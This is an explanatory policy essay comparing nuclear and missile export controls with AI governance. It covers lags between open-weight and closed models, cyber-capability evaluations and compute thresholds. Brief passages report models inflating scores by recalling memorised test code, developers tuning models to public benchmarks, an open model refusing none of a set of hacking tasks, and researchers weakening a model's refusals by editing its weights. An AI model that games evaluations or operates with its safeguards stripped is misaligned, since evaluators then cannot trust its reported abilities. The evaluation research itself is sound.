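Libya's drawings could not give it the skills of the people who had made them. Scholars call such skills tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains this as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents alone cannot pass it on. A machinist, for example, may know from the sound of a lathe that a part is about to go wrong.

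In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue from the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections that tacit knowledge, which documents cannot fully convey, is crucial to nuclear weapons. They write that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would become uninvented in an important though qualified sense. A later government would have the documents but would have to repeat much of the original work.

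Later programmes are consistent with this. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took about three and a half years. Every later country knew that a bomb was possible, and several had stolen or donated designs. If documents were enough, some of these countries should have been faster. But only the Soviet Union gave its programme comparable priority, so shortages of money and industry could also explain much of the difference in speed.

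One objection is that people can relearn the skills. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and after about three years experts judged their design workable. But the physicists did not have to build it, and tacit skill matters most in making things. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not claim that relearning is impossible, and The Independent's account of their argument says that newcomers would fail at first and learn "only slowly and painfully." Skilled people can also move. German scientists went to work in the Soviet Union after the war, and Khan took home what he had learned in the Netherlands.

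The need for tacit knowledge therefore slows a newcomer's effort to build a bomb but does not prevent it. This delay requires no enforcement by the government imposing the controls, and it may have made many formal controls appear to last longer than they did.

### The missile regime

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to restrict exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and members have agreed to normally refuse to export these. They decide case by case on smaller systems and most components. The regime has no inspectors, and each government issues its own licences.

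The regime helped to end some programmes. Argentina was developing the Condor II missile with Egypt and Iraq, using technology from European firms. President Menem's government cancelled the project in the early 1990s, after the technology became harder to get and the United States pressed Argentina to stop. South Africa gave up its large rockets before it joined the regime in 1995. Both countries were also changing their foreign policies and wanted better relations with the West, so the loss of suppliers was only part of the reason they stopped.

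A control can cause a long delay without delaying the weapons it is meant to stop, as happened in India. In 1993 Russia, under American pressure, withdrew its promise to give India the technology for a rocket engine that burns liquid hydrogen. India did not fly its own version successfully until 2014. But such engines suit satellite launchers and are of little use in missiles, which must stand ready for long periods. Meanwhile, India built long-range missiles that used other fuels.

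The regime did not stop North Korea, a non-member, from developing its own missiles from Soviet designs and selling some to Iran and Pakistan. China, also a non-member, sold missiles to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Testimony published by Iran Watch describes Chinese entities as a continuing source of missile-related items for countries such as Iran and North Korea. A buyer refused by every member could still find someone to sell it missiles, but finding a seller of bomb-grade uranium was much harder.

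Drones then proved a poor fit for the regime's categories. The regime included unmanned aircraft in order to cover cruise missiles, but a large, reusable reconnaissance drone can also carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. American firms therefore faced a presumption of refusal when they sought to export such drones, while China sold armed drones to several Middle Eastern governments that had wanted American ones. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category. Iran's Shahed attack drones carry around 50 kilograms for well over 1,000 kilometres. Their payload is too small for the strictest category, yet Russia has fired thousands of them at Ukrainian cities. The 500-kilogram threshold had become obsolete in the same way as the limits on computers.

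### What the long-lived controls had in common

Nuclear bombs require fissile material, which is scarce. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose copying nuclear nonproliferation for AI, but in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they accept that this bottleneck made nuclear controls enforceable, at enormous cost. They add that governments did not have to rebuild the system every few years. The system did keep the same target, although governments revised its rules after India's nuclear test and again after the discoveries in Iraq.

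For the first decades, the plants that made the material were also large and hard to hide. Reactors give off heat, and the old enrichment plants used as much power as a city. Centrifuges have removed much of this advantage, and this part of Kemp's argument should most concern his critics.

Few countries could supply nuclear equipment, and most of them, even the Soviet Union, wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Pakistan, China and Khan's contractors showed how much damage a few exceptions could do. Missile suppliers were more numerous and less united, and the missile regime let more technology through.

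Nuclear technology changed slowly compared with computing. An American company gave up on enriching uranium with lasers in 1999, after the national programme had spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on it, according to Acton's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. Centrifuges did improve, and the output of the best European machines rose about a hundredfold by 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. But a bomb needs the same material as in 1945, so the suppliers' list did not go out of date each time a better machine appeared. However, old machines can still produce that material, so a control that only keeps a country one generation behind does not stop it from making a bomb.

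Civilian demand for nuclear technology was small and easy to monitor, unlike demand for personal computers. Nuclear power did create a legitimate market for enriched uranium. Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to make it bomb-grade, which is why the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors. But almost no civilian customers wanted uranium enriched to 90%, so officials could refuse to sell it without the disputes with industry that repeatedly led them to raise export limits on computers.

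## How quickly do others catch up with the strongest AI models?

In 2026, developers of open-weight AI models usually needed two to eight months to match a closed model's test scores, depending on the model and the test. By comparison, the Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American atomic bomb. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and the strongest closed ones from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Restricting access to a closed model can keep its capabilities from others only until open-weight models catch up.

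### Measuring the lag

An evaluator measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score, finding the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026, on GitHub) applies this method to the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then GPT-5.4 was no longer the best closed model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not measure how long an open model would take to reach that score.

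In the same series, the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Each figure is the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest. If no better open model appears for two months, the best one available falls two months further behind.

The research institute Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind the strongest models. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points.

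The index is too uncertain to show that the lag grew. Between the two estimates, Epoch raised its scores for several older models by 3 or 4 points while GPT-5 stayed at 150. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's open-weight model of April 2026, is 148 to 159, which extends from below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all models equally and cancels out when they are compared, but a difference of one month or one point still means little.

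The lag is longer for people without the expensive chips that the largest models need. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, a small model from LG scored 74% in July 2025, about the same as the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. Epoch warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer. Its previous estimate, for open-weight models of any size, was 5 to 22 months.

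The lag used to be longer. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a replication of the same size, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. This two-year lag is a rougher figure than the recent ones because it comes from comparing two similar models, not from a common index.

### The lag in hacking ability

Several evaluators have measured the lag in hacking ability separately. The most detailed study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 required only a general technical background, and the hardest eight called for more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus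 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new.

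AISI concludes that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks. A model may also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) pooled scores from several tests using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

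The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. A model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns points for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

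On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, and their overall estimate for Kimi K3 is especially uncertain because it comes from ExploitBench alone. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, also found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but recorded no verified success by Kimi K3 on the hardest set of tasks.

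GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap a month later. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), compares it with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and offered it only to selected defenders. In 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). On that task, the lag was between four and five months.

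Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, so it has an interest in how people see open-weight releases. But CAISI also estimated a lag of around four months for GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI for hacking and finds that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models.

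Another study estimated how long a skilled human would need for the hardest hacking tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. Ten professional hackers helped set the times for 291 of the study's tasks. The study put Z.ai's February 2026 model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind the best closed models, according to *Import AI 452*.

Two experiments from November 2026 compare models' scores but don't estimate how long the weaker models would take to catch up. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises one that Wired reported, in which the testing firm Vals built two simulated company networks. The easier scenario required models to break into a network through a public website, and the harder one required them to break into one company to reach another's systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, available only through a restricted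 programme, met about 81% of all objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

Each DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model. An attacker could therefore make at least five attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model for the price of one with the OpenAI model, which would make up for some of the DeepSeek model's failures.

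The security firm A Security ran the other experiment on web applications it had built for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws per run. GLM-5.3 found 86%, the same as the best of five closed models. Each application had 14 flaws, so DeepSeek's seven-point lead amounts to about one flaw per application. None of the closed models came from Anthropic. The experiment shows that open models can do well on unfamiliar material, but not that they have overtaken the strongest closed ones.

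### Why the estimates differ

Evaluators can differ widely on how far a given model lags behind the strongest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind by yaroslavvb's count, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. The table compares the estimates for three models. CAISI's lags for GLM-5.2 follow from the release dates of the models that GLM-5.2 matched.

| Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months | Source |
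|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General index | 2.2 | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General tests | About 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | General tests | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
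| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking tests | About 4 | The Straits Times, for CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 | Barry |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored within two percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems, because both models solved nearly all of them. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An index that gives more weight to the easy tests will show a shorter lag. In AISI's study, the lag was also longer for long attacks on networks than for narrow tasks.

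A tiny difference in score can also change the lag by months, because closed models improve in steps. In Epoch's data, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, and the first closed model to match it was GPT-5, released eight months earlier. If it had scored 150.1, the first match would have been a model from autumn 2025, and the lag would have been at least two months shorter.

Estimates of a model's hacking ability can differ by about one model generation. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 roughly matches the best closed models of early 2026, but GLM-5.2 had already reached that level on AISI's narrow tasks and CAISI's tests. Even so, nearly all the hacking estimates for 2026 fit a lag of four to seven months. For general ability, the lag on tasks that resemble real work is probably longer than three or four months, given GLM-5.2's result on PortBench.

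### How others catch up

Different access controls apply to different routes to a stronger model. A developer can protect its weights from theft and restrict who uses its model, but it cannot stop a rival from having the same idea.

Much of the knowledge needed to catch up is public, because researchers publish their methods. Developers can also build on models that others have released, and falling training costs make this easier. A good model can gain new skills without another full training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows the main run. On an Anthropic test of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.2 took full control in none of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.3, announced two months later, did so in 4%.

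Rivals can also make the same advance independently. Anthropic and OpenAI announced Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the same month, and both models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI recorded. Neither company had time to copy the other's finished model, so they probably developed this ability separately, from similar knowledge, data and computing power. The lag between leading closed developers can therefore be weeks, even when open-weight models take months to catch up.

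Staff who change employers take tacit knowledge with them, as A.Q. Khan did when he left the Netherlands. In AI, this includes knowledge of failed experiments, which published papers often leave out. The lag estimates cannot distinguish knowledge gained through hiring from independent discovery, because the developer trains its own model in both cases.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, using answers from its own R1 model to train a medium-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen family. In Epoch's data, the distilled model scored 62% on the graduate-level science questions, while Alibaba's own version scored 47%. But DeepSeek had unrestricted access to R1, including the reasoning behind its answers.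 A company distilling a rival's closed model may see only the final answers, and the rival can block its accounts.

American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this without permission. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the allegation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general knowledge and programming but little about building attacks.

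That pattern has other explanations. Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking. Fable 5 also came out only about a month before Kimi K3, so Moonshot would have had time to use its answers late in training but not to build the whole model on them. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. If both allegations are true, Kimi K3's scores cannot show how much of its ability came from Fable's answers and how much from the chips.

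GLM-5.3 is evidence that distillation is not the only way to catch up. Z.ai is very unlikely to have distilled Mythos Preview unless one of the selected organisations with access passed on the model's answers. It may have distilled other closed models, but their filters would have blocked many of the answers most useful for hacking. Z.ai mentions only post-training, which could include distillation.

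A White House memorandum of April 2026 claims that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the claim was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample. GLM-5.2's results fit the claim better, since it did well on public tests and much worse on CAISI's private one. But tuning a model to the public tests can produce the same pattern without distillation.

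Public evidence is not enough to estimate how much of the catching-up comes from distillation. To measure this, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without a rival model's answers, and publish both results. Distillation probably helps most with general knowledge and programming, where closed models answer freely. Closed developers could lengthen their lead by screening customers and limiting outputs if distillation explains most of the short lag, but these measures would gain them little time if independent discovery matters more.

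Someone who steals a model's weights catches up with that model at once, but still needs chips to run it and skilled staff to improve it. In 2023, LLaMA's weights appeared on a public file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. The test results don't suggest that the leading open-weight models of 2026 are stolen copies. A copy would match the original on every test, but GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match different closed models on different tasks.

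### How far to trust the numbers

Developers tune their models to well-known public tests, which can make the lag look shorter than it is. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test Z.ai could not have trained on.

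Models can also score higher by remembering the code they are tested on. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reproduced from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Remembering the original program makes a planted change easier to spot, but it doesn't help an attacker find an unknown flaw, because the remembered code contains the flaw too. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memory may inflate the scores of both open and closed models without changing the lag between them much.

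The lag looks longer when elicitation is weak, meaning that testers don't give open-weight models the instructions, tools and computing time to perform at their best. AISI believes its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models because it was not optimised for them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the instructions Z.ai recommends. Attackers who spend months adapting one model may get more out of it than an institute does in a short test.

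The published lags are also measured against closed models that most people cannot fully use. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards off, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. The open-weight GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's hacking tasks. Anthropic's researchers also altered its weights to weaken its refusals and found that it could still do most of its normal work. A criminal whom the closed services refuse may find GLM-5.3 more useful than a stronger model, so the capability available to that person can rise sharply on the day an open-weight model is released.

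Published lags understate how far others are behind the first holder of a model, because developers have models before they release them. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch's data. Counting from the announcement would add almost four months to any lag behind o3, and OpenAI's own staff had the model even earlier. Chinese companies also have models whose weights they do not publish, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so the lag of open-weight models overstates how far behind those companies are.

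Past lags may not predict the next one. When AISI published its estimate in July 2026, it cautioned that the result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Within two months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks for Chrome. But it completed only three of Irregular's 13 longer attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The next lag also depends on whether Chinese companies keep publishing the weights of their best models.

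## Why does a fixed computing threshold for AI go out of date?

Evaluators can test an AI model only after its developer has trained it. The European Union and the United States wanted a number that the developer would know sooner, so they used training compute to identify the models that need special treatment. The MTOPS limits went out of date because ordinary computers became fast enough to exceed them, and a compute threshold for AI has the same problem. Developers also keep learning to build equally capable models with less computing, and those models fall below the threshold.

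### Why laws count training operations

Language models trained with more compute tend to predict the next word in a text better. This regular relationship, called a scaling law, makes compute a rough stand-in for capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give two further reasons to base rules on compute. Outsiders can check the amount used without learning a company's technical secrets, and compute tracks cost, so the rules fall on companies that can afford them. They concede that compute does not reliably predict performance on an individual task, which matters when the worry is one dangerous skill.

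A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training starts. Each token (a word or part of a word) requires about six operations for every weight in use: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. A regulator can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they achieved. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two.

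### The European and American thresholds

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. A general-purpose model trained with more than that counts as having "high-impact capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models, and therefore as posing systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A developer may contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

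These duties are in force. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

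The usual American figure is ten times higher, at 10^26, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, no longer in force, used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. The withdrawn licence rule for model weights also used it, and California adopted it in a 2025 law on frontier models.

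When the EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, only the largest training runs exceeded it. The first was for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Reaching the threshold has since become much easier. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a typical rate, they would reach 10^25 operations in about 18 days. xAI's 100,000-chip cluster, which opened in Memphis in July 2024, would need about three days.

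### The access effect and the performance effect

Better efficiency helps both small and large developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars, and the price performance of hardware, *f_h*, determines how many operations the money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, determines how well an AI model trained with those operations performs. Performance is therefore *p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)), and it rises for a given investment as either chips or algorithms improve.

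The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys a better model than before. Suppose a company with $100 million, a start-up with $1 million and a hobbyist with $1,000 all want a model that can find flaws in software. As efficiency improves, the company can build one first, then the start-up and finally the hobbyist. By the time the hobbyist can, the company can train a much stronger model.

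Cheaper chips bring more developers over a fixed threshold, because each can afford more operations. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so they can stay under it.

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that all developers share the same improvements and that nobody can use a model trained by someone else. In practice, the largest companies have raised their spending fastest and keep some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. Published weights narrow it, because they give hobbyists a finished model at once. The lead also shrinks if performance stops improving or further gains stop being useful. Handwritten digit recognition reached that point in the early 2000s, when programs passed 99% accuracy.

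### How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

If a capability needs *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the same capability needs *C*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. The requirement falls tenfold when *g*^*t* = 10, which takes ln(10)/ln(*g*) years. A capability that needed 10^26 operations, the American threshold, would then need only 10^25, the European threshold.

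Pilz and colleagues cite two estimates for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match an influential 2012 program fell by 97.7% in seven years, a factor of about 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found that the compute needed halved every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 a year. For language models, *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from 3 (Ho and colleagues, 2024) to 60 (Scher, 2025) a year, and also cites Ho (2026). The table applies the formula to these estimates and to two rates within the range.

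| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Years until a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (images) | 1.7× | 4.3 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (images) | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues (language) | 3× | 2.1 |
| Within the range for language | 6× | 1.3 |
| Within the range for language | 16× | 0.8 |
| Scher (language) | 60× | 0.6 |

Even the slowest rate for language models is fast compared with lawmaking. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. At a threefold gain in efficiency each year, training an equally good model would have taken less than 10^25 operations by November 2023, about eight months after GPT-4's release. European negotiators agreed on the final AI Act the following month.

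The estimates for language models probably differ so widely because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues used data on how well 231 language models predict text, which mainly reflects the long first phase of training. Developers now gain much of a model's practical skill after that phase, often with little extra compute, and estimates based on tests of practical skill include those gains. Such estimates may also include the benefits of distillation, because the smaller model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model it learns from. Secrecy makes the problem worse because researchers have to rely on the few models with known training compute or guess the rest.

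The highest rate is unlikely to describe steady progress over several years. If the computation needed for training fell 60-fold each year, a model as good as GPT-4 would have needed about 3 × 10^20 operations by December 2025, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 used in 2020. If it fell threefold each year, the model would have needed about 10^24. But a rate that includes distillation and later training may suit a regulator who wants to know how soon other developers can reproduce a capability, since those developers will use every shortcut available.

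Restricting compute could also slow these gains. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test better algorithms. A threshold that only triggers safety duties does not slow them, because developers can still run as many experiments as they like. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI systems may take over much of this research relatively early and make efficiency improve even faster.

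### The thresholds and actual models

According to Epoch AI's table of models, DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released in December 2025, used an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of GPT-4's total. It scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the uncertainty ranges for the two scores do not overlap. Despite being much more capable, DeepSeek-V3.2 is below both thresholds, while GPT-4 exceeds the European one.

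| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |

The comparison with GPT-4 is not enough to tell which efficiency estimate is right. A fivefold saving over 33 months works out to 1.8 times a year, but that is a minimum, because DeepSeek-V3.2 is far more capable than GPT-4. Comparing models with equal scores is also unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute, which would imply a gain of about 4,000 times a year if efficiency alone explained it. Most of the difference in compute must come from how the two companies built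 their models or from errors in the estimates.

Compute also doesn't reliably show which of two recent models is stronger. If Epoch's speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4 is right, that model used more than 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored one point higher. Other strong open-weight models in the table are also below the European threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026, which used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations and scored 148.

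### What the count leaves out

Training compute does not include the computing a model uses when it runs. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model writes a working program in one attempt out of ten, and an automatic test can tell which programs work. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them will produce at least one working program 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20), without any more training.

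*Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as a loophole in training-compute thresholds. Regulators could also monitor computing at run time, but the same paper warns that a limit set there would go out of date too, as models come to need less computing for the same work. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, leaves a related gap. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can therefore add a dangerous skill to a model while hardly changing its total training compute.

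Distillation, in which one model is trained on a stronger model's outputs, makes it unclear whose compute to count. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the compute used to run the stronger model during the other's training, but not the far larger amount used to train the stronger model. If a developer buys or collects a set of answers, an auditor can hardly tell which ones a model wrote, or which model wrote them. Merging models creates a similar problem. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10^25 operations to train, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, although they admit that this could help a developer hide compute.

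Training compute figures are also missing for most leading closed models. Epoch's table has none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it marks the figure for GPT-5 as speculative. The Commission can learn more from developers' notifications, but outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold covers the right models. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. That would find some developers who under-report, along with others who have become more efficient.

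### Revising the threshold, or using it differently

Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." Defenders reply that the number can be changed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the AI Act lets the Commission do so without the full approval of the European Parliament. But this power helps only if the Commission uses it in time. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would present its plans that September. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

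The Commission would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, because 10^25 includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk and could leave regulators with too many to assess. Their forecasts for three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models past 10^25. However, a 10^26 threshold would let a developer build a much more capable model than before without notifying anyone.

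Compute for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold that keeps up with them must rise tenfold every 17 to 20 months. But to track a fixed capability of language models, the threshold must fall tenfold every 7 to 25 months. No single threshold can do both, so revising it works only if the regulator first decides whether to track the largest models or a particular danger.

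A threshold can also serve as a first filter, followed by closer examination. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it as a trigger for reporting and evaluation. The AI Act allows for mistakes in both directions, since a developer can contest its model's classification and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that is below the threshold. Designation works only if the Commission or its scientific advisers test models that nobody was required to report. If the weights are going to be public, they would have to test the model before release, because nobody can recall the copies.

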